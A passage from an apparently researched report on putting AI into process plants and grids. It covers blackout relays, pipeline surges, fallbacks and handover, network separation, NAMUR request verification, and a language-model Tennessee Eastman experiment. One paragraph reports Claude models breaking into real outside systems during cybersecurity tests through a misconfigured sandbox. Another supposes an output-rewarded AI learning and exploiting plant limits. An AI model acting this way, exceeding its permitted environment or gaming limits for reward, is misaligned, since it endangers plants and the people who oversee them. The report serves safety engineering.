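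The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, where several overloaded or sagging lines failed after 15:05, some because they touched trees. At 16:05:57 the major Sammis-Star line disconnected, although nothing on it had failed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), its protective relay divided the voltage by the current and treated a low result as a sign of a distant short circuit. A heavy overload can also produce a low result. If the voltage falls by 10 percent while the current rises by 80 percent, the result is half its usual value.

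Relays with similar settings disconnected thirteen more important lines in the next five minutes. All of these relays worked as their engineers had set them. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and the blackout affected an estimated 50 million people. The Task Force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have kept running for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, which might have given operators time to disconnect some customers and keep the power on for the rest.

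Disconnection also limited the damage. Most of New England separated from the failing area with enough power stations to supply itself, and did not lose electricity.

In the 2025 Iberian blackout, the problem was high voltage. Power stations help control voltage by absorbing or supplying reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When a station that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, which can make other stations disconnect. The times below come from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, and from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

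| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Voltage and power swing back and forth twice. Operators calm the swings by measures such as cutting exports, which also raises the voltage |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
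| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and both grids collapse |

The automatic defence plans disconnected customers, which helps when a grid has too little generation. But lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages, so this could not correct an overvoltage. Nearly 60 million people live in the area that lost power, and the last supplies returned after about 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

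The 2003 relays operated as set, but some of the Spanish plants broke the rules. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the final investigation found some overvoltage settings below the required limits and at least ten disconnections that did not meet requirements. Investigators could not establish the cause of most of the early trips. Even correct settings would have left little margin. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, the grid could run at up to 435 kV, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV.

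An AI could start a similar sequence through its own fallback. Suppose 20 solar parks of 100 MW each use the same AI, and each park disconnects if the AI fails. A faulty update could remove 2,000 MW at once, about as much as the first three trips in Spain. Disconnecting would keep each park safe but might endanger the grid. It would be better for the parks to stay connected under conventional control. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, warns in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that even without a failure, solar plants can change output within seconds to follow prices, which suits each plant's owner but can unsettle the grid.

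### The pressure surge in a pipeline

If water is flowing through a long pipe at 2 metres a second and a valve at the end closes instantly, only the water next to the valve stops at first. The stoppage then travels back along the pipe as a pressure wave at about 1,000 metres a second.

After one second, 1,000 metres of water have stopped. For each square metre of the pipe's cross-section, this water has a mass of 1,000,000 kg, and it has lost 2 metres a second of speed. The force needed equals the momentum lost per second, which is 2,000,000 newtons on each square metre, or 2 megapascals (MPa). In general:

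pressure surge = density × wave speed × change in velocity

The surge adds to the normal pressure, so a pipeline that runs at 5 MPa and can withstand 6 MPa could burst even though the valve responded correctly to the interlock. Beyond the valve, the pressure drops instead because the water keeps moving away.

The formula gives the full surge if the valve closes before the wave can travel to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes 20 seconds in a 10 km pipe. If the flow instead stops evenly over 200 seconds, the surge is about a tenth as large, or 0.2 MPa. The reactor's feed pipe might be 50 metres long, so the wave returns in a tenth of a second, and a valve that takes two seconds to close is slow enough to avoid the full surge.

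Engineers can therefore design a pipeline's trip as a sequence in which the pumps slow down, a relief valve opens if needed, and the main valve closes gradually, although a leak then continues for longer. An AI can also cause a surge without any trip. If it slows the flow from 2 metres a second to 1 within a few seconds, the pressure in the long pipe rises by 1 MPa, even if both speeds are within the permitted range. A limit on how quickly the AI can change the flow prevents this.

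### Why chemical accidents concentrate in startup and shutdown

After a trip, a chemical plant has to start again. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. That estimate rests on data from the early 1990s or earlier, so the exact ratio may have changed. The CSB also cites a 2010 study in which startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events accounted for half of refinery incidents.

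Startup can go wrong for practical reasons. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American chemical engineers' institute, lists inexact instructions, empty feed tanks, valves in the wrong position, tired operators and pressure to resume production. Continuous plants may start up so rarely that staff have little experience of it. Operators also run many automatic systems by hand during startup, as CSB (2005) points out, while flows, levels, temperatures and pressures are changing. Some interlocks also interfere with startup. A low-flow trip, for example, would prevent the plant from ever starting, so staff may have to override it until the flow is established.

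In March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery flooded during startup. The resulting explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to Safety News Alert. Three years later, two people died at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia during a restart after a control system upgrade. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that the operators had too little training on the new controls. An owner who adds an AI to a plant during a long shutdown would also be restarting it with unfamiliar controls.

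A plant can also become dangerous after it has been shut down. At First Chemical in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column had been shut down for five weeks, and staff thought it was isolated. Steam leaking through manual valves heated the 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside until it decomposed and exploded.

These hazards add to the risk from an AI that often trips the reactor. Suppose one restart in 10,000 ends in a serious accident. If the AI trips the reactor every week, restarts alone would cause an average of 0.0052 serious accidents a year, or about one every 190 years, even if the interlock works every time.

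### What takes over from the AI?

Because shutdown has its own dangers, designers need options between normal operation and a full shutdown. Alhazmi gave the language model four prepared procedures: cutting production by 25 percent, cutting it by 50 percent, lowering the pressure, and moving to the lowest rate at which the plant runs stably. The same procedures are useful when the AI itself has to be disconnected.

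| Fallback | In the reactor | When it works well | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The feed stays at 103 units | The AI's signal disappears briefly | The last value was the mistake, or the cooling weakens |
| Conventional control | A pressure controller sets the feed | The plant is near its usual conditions | The controller's settings no longer suit the plant |
| Reduced output | The feed falls to 50 units | The cause is unclear and staff need time | The equipment is unstable at low flow, or others depend on the output |
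| Manual operation | An operator sets the feed | The process is slow and the fault unusual | Events move faster than the operator |

Designers can use these fallbacks in sequence. The reactor might hold its feed for two minutes, switch to conventional control if the AI is still unavailable, and reduce output if the pressure is still rising.

A fallback also has to be fast enough. In Spain, operators had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, but had to connect them by hand. ENTSO-E found that about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and that there was no time to connect the rest. After 12:22, Red Eléctrica also chose a gas-fired power station to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00, almost 90 minutes after the grid collapsed.

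### The handover, step by step

Suppose the AI has set the reactor's feed at 103 units, the pressure is 2,760 kPa, and the AI stops responding. A handover to a conventional pressure controller could go as follows:

1. A monitor notices that the AI has missed several expected signals. It could also act on a failed check or an operator's button.
2. The control system blocks new commands from the AI and cancels any that are waiting. Otherwise a delayed command could arrive after the handover.
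3. The feed stays at 103 units while the system checks that the pressure sensor and the feed valve work.
4. The pressure controller adjusts its internal values until its own output is also 103, and then takes over.
5. The operator's screen shows what is now in control, why the change happened, and which of the AI's earlier changes are still in force.
6. The controller brings the pressure back to 2,700 kPa. If the pressure keeps rising, the next fallback begins.
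7. The AI stays disconnected until someone has found the cause and reset the system.

Engineers call the fourth step bumpless transfer. A common type of controller adds two terms. One is proportional to the current error, and the other, called the integral, builds up from past errors:

feed = 0.1 × (2,700 − pressure) + integral

At 2,760 kPa the first term is −6. If the integral still has its old value of 100, the controller's output is 94 units, and the feed drops by 9 units at once. The jump could be larger if the controller has been running in the background for weeks, adding up errors it could not correct, because its integral may then be far from any sensible value. To avoid the jump, the control system sets the integral to 109 just before the switch, which makes the output −6 + 109 = 103. The controller then lowers the feed gradually, with a typical setting perhaps starting at 0.3 units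 a minute.

A smooth handover is wrong if the AI's last value was dangerous. From a feed rate of 130 units, cutting 0.3 units a minute would be far too slow to prevent a trip. The system should instead move as fast as the equipment allows to a feed rate known to be safe. The designer therefore needs separate handovers for an AI that has stopped responding and one that has made a bad change.

The handover also uses up part of the margin. If the pressure rises by 20 kPa a minute, detection takes two minutes and a feed cut takes another five to work, the pressure climbs 140 kPa in that time. To stay within a limit of 3,000 kPa, the handover then has to begin before the pressure passes 2,860 kPa.

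### Keeping the fallback usable

A conventional controller kept as a fallback may no longer suit the plant after two years idle. Deposits may have built up in the cooling system, or engineers may have replaced the feed valve. Someone has to keep adjusting the controller as the plant changes. The fallback also needs its own working sensors, computer, power supply and operator screens. If it runs on the server that hosts the AI, one failure can disable both.

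Manual operation needs enough people on each shift, current written procedures and regular practice, since operators lose skills they do not use. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that owners' safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI. They also recommend contracts that let the operator disable AI features built into a supplier's equipment, since the owner might otherwise have no way to turn them off.

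The best way to show that a fallback works is to use it. Grid operators face a similar problem with black starts, in which a power station restarts without outside electricity. T&D World reports that the Iberian investigation recommended testing black starts, preferably every three years or after a major event. A plant can practise far more often, for example by running without the AI for one shift a month. At that rate, it would take two and a half years to complete the 30 successful handovers in a row that would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. The owner can also use each test to measure how much the AI improves production.

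### Why needless trips weaken protection

A needless trip shuts the plant down when there is no danger, for example because a transmitter is faulty. If each trip stops production for eight hours, 50 trips a year stop it for almost 17 days. Staff who have seen 49 false trips will probably assume that the next one is false too, which gives them a reason to override the interlock or raise its trip point. CSB warns against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting a startup or shutdown, when the pressure to resume production is greatest. Overriding the reactor's interlock for one eight-hour shift a week would add 0.048 to its probability of failure on demand, which is otherwise 0.005.

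When an AI drives the reactor to 3,000 kPa, the trip is needed, but it loses as much production and creates the same temptation as a needless one. An AI that maximises output has a reason to run close to the limit, because more feed means more product and more pressure. Suppose the pressure is normally distributed around the AI's target with a standard deviation of 30 kPa, and there is one independent chance an hour that it crosses the trip point.

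| AI's pressure target (kPa) | Expected crossings of 3,000 kPa |
|---|---|
| 2,850 | One in 400 years |
| 2,900 | About four a year |
| 2,950 | More than one a day |

Real disturbances are often larger than a normal distribution predicts, so the first figure is too optimistic. Still, a small gain in output can make rare trips routine. The owner can prevent this by capping the AI's target well below the trip point and subtracting the full cost of every trip from the AI's reported savings.

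The AI's instructions matter as well. Alhazmi told the language model to put safety, equipment and continued operation ahead of product quality and profit. In the scenarios that would otherwise have tripped the plant, pressure peaked at an average of 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 kPa under a conventional controller tuned for the plant's economics. The lower peak came with about 19 percent less feed.

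## Can the plant network stay separate when the AI needs its data?

Network separation limits which equipment the AI can reach, while range limits, interlocks and fallbacks deal with an AI that can already change something in the plant. But an AI that recommends or sets the reactor's feed rate needs a steady supply of pressure, flow and temperature readings, so it needs some connection to the plant. The readings can leave through equipment that physically carries data in only one direction. The AI's answer then has to come back by another route, which can remove much of the protection.

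### Zones and conduits

Under IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, engineers divide a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements. A conduit is a communication path between zones, and engineers must list each one and decide what may pass through it. Zones don't have to follow the Purdue levels, so two reactors at the same level can be in separate zones to keep trouble in one network from spreading to the other.

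In the reactor example, the safety instrumented system might form one zone, the feed controller and operator screens another, and the archive of past readings a third. The AI runs on a server in the business network. A buffer network, also called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), sits between the business network and the plant, with a firewall on each side. No connection should run straight through it. The archive sends a copy of its readings to a server in the buffer, and the AI reads the copy.

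Suppose the plant has 400 networked devices. On one undivided network, a faulty or compromised AI server could send messages to all of them. With a working buffer in between, it can reach only the server that holds the copied readings. An intruder who wanted to change the feed rate would have to get through that server, then the archive, then the control zone.

The standard grades security by the kind of violation a zone should withstand, from casual or accidental misuse at the lowest level to attacks by skilled people with large resources at the highest. An AI error does not fit this scale well because it is accidental, yet an agent that can write and run code may get past barriers designed only for accidents. An owner should probably choose the level based on what the AI can do, even if nobody expects it to do harm.

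### Barriers made of hardware and barriers made of rules

A firewall compares each message with a list of rules, such as "the archive may send readings to the buffer server", and blocks any message they do not allow. Someone can change a rule in seconds without any visible change in the plant.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware to let data flow in only one direction. In a common design, the plant side has a light source, the business side has a light sensor, and a single optical fibre joins them. Because the business side has no light source, nobody can send a message back through that fibre, even with a stolen password or a wrongly set rule.

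| Barrier | What it prevents physically | What depends on configuration or people |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap (no network link) | Any network message, in either direction | USB sticks, visiting laptops, a forgotten modem |
| One-way gateway | Any message against its direction | Which data it sends, and whether a second route exists |
| Firewall | Nothing | Which devices may communicate, and how |
| Buffer network with two firewalls | Nothing | Whether a connection can pass straight through |
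| Virtual network (VLAN), where software separates traffic on shared cables | Nothing | Which devices belong to which network |
| Jump host, a restricted computer that remote users must log in to first | Nothing | Who can log in, and what they can reach from there |

Two firewalls are safer than one, but like redundant interlocks they can fail together, for instance when one team copies its rules from one firewall to the other. Suppose each firewall has a 5 percent chance of having a wrong rule that would let the AI server through. If a fifth of these mistakes affect both firewalls, the chance that both are open is about 1.2 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if the mistakes were independent.

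Isolation that depends on configuration can also be missing without anyone noticing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

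An owner can test the separation by trying to reach the plant's equipment from the AI's server. Every attempt should fail except the permitted one, and staff should repeat the test after each change to the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that ordinary active scanning may knock a legacy device offline, so a planned shutdown is a good time for the test.

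### The readings go out

With a one-way gateway, a pressure reading reaches the AI as follows:

1. The pressure transmitter sends 2,760 kPa to the controller.
2. The archive stores the value with the time.
3. The plant side of the gateway packs the value into a message and sends it across the fibre.
4. The business side unpacks the message and adds the value to a copy of the archive.
5. The AI reads the copy.

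Most network software waits for an acknowledgement of what it sends, but none can come back across the fibre, so software on the plant side has to issue the acknowledgements itself. The business side also cannot request a lost message again, so the gateway can number its messages and send each one twice. If one message in 1,000 is lost, independently of the others, a plant that sends 1,000 readings a second would lose 86,400 a day if it sent each once, but only about 86 if it sent each twice. The numbering would show which ones were missing.

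A cheaper arrangement uses a firewall that only allows connections started from inside the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of OT this way, or through an intermediary, so that the AI has no lasting access to the plant. However, these outgoing connections still carry replies. The AI cannot change anything if the plant's software only checks the reply for a receipt, but if an engineer later programs the software to read a new feed rate from the reply, the AI can control the reactor through a connection that the firewall still treats as outgoing. For data that goes to business networks, the agencies also recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which hold data before it moves on.

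Sending data out of the plant network also creates risk, because it exposes information. CISA and ASD's ACSC single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related documents, which stay useful to an attacker for years. A pressure reading quickly loses most of its usefulness, but a model trained on readings may retain traces of them for much longer. An AI that recommends a feed rate needs pressures and flows, but rarely the drawings of the trip logic.

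The route also adds a delay on top of the AI's own response time. If the archive sends its data every five minutes, a recommendation can be based on readings that are more than five minutes old. Each recommendation should include the time its readings were taken, so that the plant can reject it if they are too old.

### The answer comes back

The simplest return path from the AI to the plant network is through a person. If the AI displays a wrong feed rate of 130 units on a business computer and an operator types it in at the control room, the error reaches the controller even though the one-way gateway has worked as designed. Separation still prevents the AI from changing the cooling or disabling an alarm by itself. But the plant's only protections against bad advice are the operator's judgement and any limits the control system places on operators.

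People can also carry files across, such as a revised control program that an AI wrote. CISA treats removable media as a significant route for attackers because many OT systems are isolated. It recommends encryption, strict access rules, regular audits and a check of the file's cryptographic signature. A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the program may still contain errors.

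Some owners will want the AI's answer to return automatically. They could install a second one-way gateway pointing inwards, but two gateways in opposite directions make a two-way connection, so the protection then depends on limiting what the inward gateway can carry. For example, it might accept a single number between 95.0 and 105.0, in steps of 0.1, once every ten minutes. That allows 101 possible messages, and the receiving software can only treat each as a feed rate. An intruder who took over the AI could choose a bad feed rate within the range, but could not send a program or a command for another valve. If the gateway accepted arbitrary files, the intruder would have far more options.

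Direct write access, the least restrictive arrangement, lets the AI log in to the control system and change the setpoint itself. The owner then has to rely on permissions to limit what the AI can change. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. The reactor's AI could then read the pressure and change the feed setpoint, but not change the trip setting.

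### NAMUR's verification of request

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has developed an approach between read-only access and direct control. Its recommendation NE 175 describes the NAMUR Open Architecture, which leaves the existing control system in place and adds a second channel beside it. The architecture has three domains: core process control, an area for plant-specific monitoring and optimisation that the owner controls and uses as a buffer, and central monitoring and optimisation beyond that buffer. According to *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2025), NE 175 gives outside applications read-only access, and NE 178 then lets them propose changes.

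Under NE 178, an outside program submits a request, and servers on the owner's side check it before anything in the plant changes. Pakala and Diedrich's *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the steps as they stood when NE 178 was still a draft. Suppose an outside AI asks the reactor to produce 3 percent more.

1. **Authentication and authorisation.** A request server checks who sent the request and whether that sender may make it. A sender that fails to authenticate gets no feedback.
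2. **Verification.** The server applies true-or-false rules written by the plant's owner, for instance that no request may raise production by more than 5 percent.
3. **Mapping.** The AI does not know the plant's internal addresses, so a server translates "3 percent more" into a change of the feed setpoint from 100 to 103 units.
4. **Acceptance.** A server on the plant side checks whether the plant is in a suitable state. It might refuse during a startup, or when the staff who need to monitor the change are absent.
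5. **Mapping verification.** The server checks whether the translated change is needed and possible. If a request involves several changes and one of them is impossible, it rejects them all.
6. **Execution and feedback.** The plant makes the change, and the request server reports the outcome to the AI. The plant-side server never communicates with the AI directly, and the system stores every request and reply with the time.

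The all-or-nothing rule in the fifth step is useful in the reactor. If the AI requests more feed and more cooling when the cooling is already at full power, the plant makes neither change. A system that handled the two requests separately might increase only the feed.

Pakala and Diedrich demonstrated the sequence on a single water tank. The outside program could only ask to open or close the valve that lets water in. When it asked to close the valve, the plant-side server read the water level and accepted the request only if the level was above the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum, because the supply might stay off indefinitely. A chemical plant would need rules for far more requests and states, and the demonstration doesn't show how hard those rules are to write.

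Those rules are validators, so they don't check anything the owner left out, such as the state of the cooling. In the demonstration, the sender also rated the priority and impact of its requests. An AI that misunderstands the reactor will probably misjudge the impact too, so the plant should assess it independently.

Feedback on requests can reveal a plant's limits, although Valve World Expo, in its notice of the published recommendation, reports that the feedback tells the sender how a request is progressing without revealing internal information about the plant. An AI that learns that the plant accepted 105 units and rejected 106 has found the limit. If it is rewarded for output, it may then ask for 105 every day, so the reactor has to be able to run at the limit continuously.

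NE 178 also calls for efforts to automate the acceptance step and keep people out of it, according to Pakala and Diedrich. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer to keep a person involved. An owner could partly follow both by requiring the operator's approval only for larger changes.

### How separate are real plants?

The available figures suggest that many plant networks are poorly separated from business networks, but most of these figures come from companies that sell the remedy. Dragos, which sells OT monitoring and assessments, found that separation between IT and OT was weak, though not necessarily absent, in 81 percent of its service reports, according to its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*. Some of its customers will have called because something had gone wrong, while others may take security more seriously than most, so the figure could be too high or too low for industry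 as a whole.

Forescout, which sells segmentation tools, found that only 13 percent of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). OT devices often shared a segment with other company equipment, which is a weakness. But full isolation is a strict test. The reactor's archive has one permitted path to a buffer, so it would presumably fail even if the engineers had designed that path well.

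Claroty, another seller of OT security, analysed more than 45 million devices at 30,000 sites. Its *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* (November 2026) reports games consoles, entertainment devices and connected cars on OT, healthcare and commercial networks. Tens of thousands of devices is at most about 0.2 percent of the total, but it could average one or more per site. A console on a control network suggests that nobody is enforcing the rules about what may connect.

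Some equipment can be reached from the public internet without passing through a business network. The *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* counted nearly 20 million OT-related devices visible on the public internet. It also reported a 332 percent increase in exposed devices and services, though better detection may account for some of the increase. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, did the research jointly with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory. Because the report counts devices rather than sites, it does not show what share of plants are exposed. It also does not show how many of the devices could move a valve.

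In the training company SANS's 2025 survey of people who work in the field, 22 percent of 330 respondents had had a security incident in their OT in the past year, according to Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*. In the 2026 survey the figure was 34 percent of 696 respondents, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. The difference would be too large to be chance if the samples were random. They are not, and the number of respondents more than doubled, so a change in who answered may explain part of the rise. Security companies also sponsor the surveys, as Dragos acknowledges in *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) and Claroty in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*.

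The kinds of incident matter more here than the total. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compromised accounts shared between IT and OT were among the most common in 2026, at 31 percent, level with ransomware. An owner who lets staff use one password on both sides can lose much of the benefit of even an excellent buffer network. Muncaster also reports that effects on safety rose from 8 to 13 percent, but the trend is uncertain because the 8 percent represents only about six incidents in the 2025 survey.

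Some evidence suggests that separation works. According to the SANS Institute, the same intrusions were slower, easier to notice and easier to manage in plants with a defensible architecture. The institute attributes this to structure rather than better tools or more staff, though well-structured plants may also be better run.

Managers may overestimate what they have. Every security chief who answered the 2026 survey expected their plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its IT, and 38 percent expected to run indefinitely on isolated plant systems. Only 14 percent of the leaders reported routine technical tests. (Zorz notes that SANS had a smaller sample of leaders than of practitioners.)

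### Vendor clouds and remote access

Suppliers and engineers often need to reach a plant from elsewhere. About half of the incidents in the 2025 survey (roughly 36 of 73) involved unauthorised access from outside, with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. Christopher treats these cases as evidence that remote access is the weakest link, although an outside attacker can get in by other means. Dragos reports in *Launched*, the announcement of its yearly review, that 73 percent of all its incident response cases involved stolen credentials for a jump host or a VPN (an encrypted remote connection), which the owner had deliberately set up as a way in.

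Almost a third of the respondents in 2025 had no formal central inventory of remote access points. An owner who does not know all the ways into a plant cannot tell which of them an AI could use. No more than 13 percent of respondents had fully introduced session recording or approval of each session as it starts.

Cloud services make the boundary harder to draw. Only 17 percent of the 2025 respondents reported no cloud use, so a fully disconnected company is now unusual. The other 83 percent is not the share of plants connected to a cloud, because it includes companies that use the cloud only for business IT and some respondents who were unsure.

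CISA and ASD's ACSC say some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to function, which gives plants a new reason to connect. If the reactor's feed controller contacts its supplier's servers directly, it bypasses the buffer network, and the owner may not know which version of the model is running. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether the AI can run on the owner's premises without a constant connection. Running it there keeps the readings at the plant and lets the AI keep working during an internet outage. It also puts the AI closer to the controllers, so the AI needs its own zone with tightly limited conduits.

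### What zero trust adds

Designers who separate networks into zones have traditionally trusted anything inside a zone. Under zero trust, each person, device and program has to prove its identity even inside a zone, and permission depends on who is asking, for what and in which circumstances. Designers also assume that an intruder is already inside and try to limit how far the intruder can go. CISA's guidance of 29 April 2026, written with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, adapts this approach to OT.

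The reactor's AI would have its own account. It could read 20 measurements and request changes to one setpoint, and the control system would refuse any other request, even if the AI server were in the control zone. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise want logs to record the AI under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If the AI used an operator's account, investigators could not tell whether the AI or the operator had raised the feed, and the owner could not block the AI without also blocking the operator.

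CISA considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply IT-style zero trust wholesale to OT. Many older controllers cannot check identities, so the owner has to put that check in a device above them. If the account server fails while a reactor's pressure is rising, the operator must still be able to cut the feed. CISA lists emergency overrides among the areas where disruption is most likely, and wants people who understand both IT and OT to plan them.

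To address the shared accounts in the SANS survey, CISA's guidance also advises against any direct link between IT and OT identity systems. CISA also wants each zone to keep its critical functions running without outside networks. The reactor's safe operation must therefore never depend on an AI on the business network.

Zero trust does not judge the content of a permitted command, so the plant still needs its range limits and validators.

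### Is strict separation worth its cost?

A one-way gateway lets readings out of the plant network, so the owner keeps remote monitoring, early warnings of equipment trouble and the AI's advice. The owner gives up remote repairs and automatic changes from outside. This weakens critics' argument that strict separation deprives owners of useful data. Critics also argue that separation delays software patches.

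Patches are a stronger objection because they have to enter the plant network. Without an inward connection, staff carry them in by hand, which takes time and creates another route for malicious software. But patching would still be slow with a connection. CISA describes reviews of engineering, safety, operations and maintenance before any change, with full backups before and after, and many plants can rarely stop for the work.

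Suppose, using invented numbers, that separation blocks all but one in 50 attempted intrusions, and that late patches make each attempt that gets through three times as likely to succeed. The separated plant then has 3/50, or about a seventeenth, of the risk of a connected plant that is patched promptly. If a misconfiguration silently removes the barrier, the separated plant has three times the connected plant's risk, because it is now connected too and its patches are still late. On these assumptions, separation is the better choice unless the barrier is missing more than about a third of the time. The example shows why an owner who relies on separation has to keep testing it, and why CISA warns against buying equipment whose only security is the assumption that it sits on an isolated network.

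The choice also depends on how quickly the AI's output must be applied. The reactor's feed rate changes at most once every ten minutes, so the owner can send readings out through a one-way gateway and have an operator enter the AI's recommendations with little loss of production. Manual entry is too slow for an AI that balances a power grid within seconds. That AI needs an automated connection into the control network, which the owner can restrict to a few kinds of request.

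## What have experiments with language models in control of a process shown?

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models send wrong commands to a plant and how many of those commands the checks stop, mostly on simulated plants and small laboratory rigs. In August 2026, Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, reported that a language model had kept the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant within its limits in all 39 trials. The model also did so with the checks switched off, which might suggest that the checks are unnecessary.

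### The Tennessee Eastman experiment

The simulated plant trips if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the level in one of three vessels gets too high or too low. Regulatory control ran the plant throughout, but Alhazmi switched off two parts of the published control scheme. The composition trims keep the mixture of raw materials right, and the override loops cut production when the plant nears a limit. The language model could switch either part back on.

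Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios. Five contain disturbances that regulatory control can handle alone, so the right response is to do nothing. Five contain disturbances that drive the plant to a pressure trip if regulatory control acts alone. The other three require a change of product grade that regulatory control cannot follow. Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise, which gave 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours for each configuration. An episode counted as a failure if the plant tripped or the model shut it down.

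The software called the model when an alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times an episode. Each call went as follows:

1. The software turned the measurements into a summary of alarms, trends and the time left before each limit.
2. The model could try out an action in a simulation of the plant, which did not include the true disturbance.
3. The model named a cause from a list of twelve and chose one action. It could change one of nine setpoints, switch on the trims or the overrides, start one of four prepared procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way.
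4. A validator checked the range and size of the change, the time since the last one and the number of actions already used. For setpoint changes and for switching on the trims or overrides, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected an action that would cause a trip, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or use up too much of the pressure or temperature margin.
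5. After a rejection, the model received the reasons and could revise its proposal once. Accepted actions took effect after three simulated minutes.

Alhazmi tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort, and two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None had any training for the task.

| Configuration | Episodes within limits, of 39 | Proposals rejected | Model cost per episode |
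|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control alone | 24 | | |
| Regulatory control with trims and overrides on | 39 | | |
| Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 3 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 | $0.07 |

Regulatory control by itself failed in all 15 episodes designed to trip it and in no others. The differences between the four model configurations are small enough to be due to chance.

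The summary at first listed the target and measured product grades but not the difference between them. With that summary, Sonnet 5 did nothing in all three runs of one scenario, which left the grade 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the difference, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. A validator could not have caught the mistake, because the model had proposed no action to check.

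### Would the plant have been safe without the checks?

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes with Sonnet 5 at high effort, first without the simulation check and then without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original run, the simulation check had never rejected anything, and the fixed limits had rejected three proposals, all at or barely beyond a limit. In the run without any validator, the plant carried out those three proposals unchanged and without harm. For these episodes, Alhazmi is right to conclude that the good results came from the model's own decisions, rather than from a validator that kept rejecting bad proposals until a safe one came along.

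A plant may still need the validator despite this result. Suppose the validator prevents a trip in one episode out of 100. The chance that 39 episodes include no such case is 0.99 to the power of 39, or 68 percent. An experiment of this size would therefore usually miss the benefit of a validator that is well worth having.

The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score says about the model. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is:

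1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| What counts as one independent trial | Trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each episode | 39 | 7% |
| Each scenario | 13 | 21% |
| Each scenario designed to cause a trip | 5 | 45% |

The three runs of each scenario share a disturbance, so the right figure for the whole set is between 7 and 21 percent. Five scenarios are too few to rule out a 45 percent failure rate in dangerous situations, but that figure is not an estimate of the actual rate. Repeating the episodes without the checks also adds no new scenarios.

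The test also left other protections in place. The model still had no command for moving a valve directly, and it could still try out its actions in the simulation first. Alhazmi removed the checks only for the configuration that had needed them least. The validator rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2, nine times as many as from that configuration, and nobody has tested how those would have affected the plant. Alhazmi keeps the validator in the proposed design as an independent layer of protection.

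### Three trips in 156 episodes

Sonnet 5 at low reasoning effort tripped the plant in a scenario where the raw materials were out of balance while production was high. It misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve, switched on the override loops and kept correcting setpoints. The imbalance persisted, and liquid filled the stripper, a column that purifies the product, until the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. At high effort, in the same scenario with the same noise, the model found the imbalance, switched on the trims and cut production in stages to keep the levels steady. A single pair of runs is weak evidence that more reasoning prevents trips in general.

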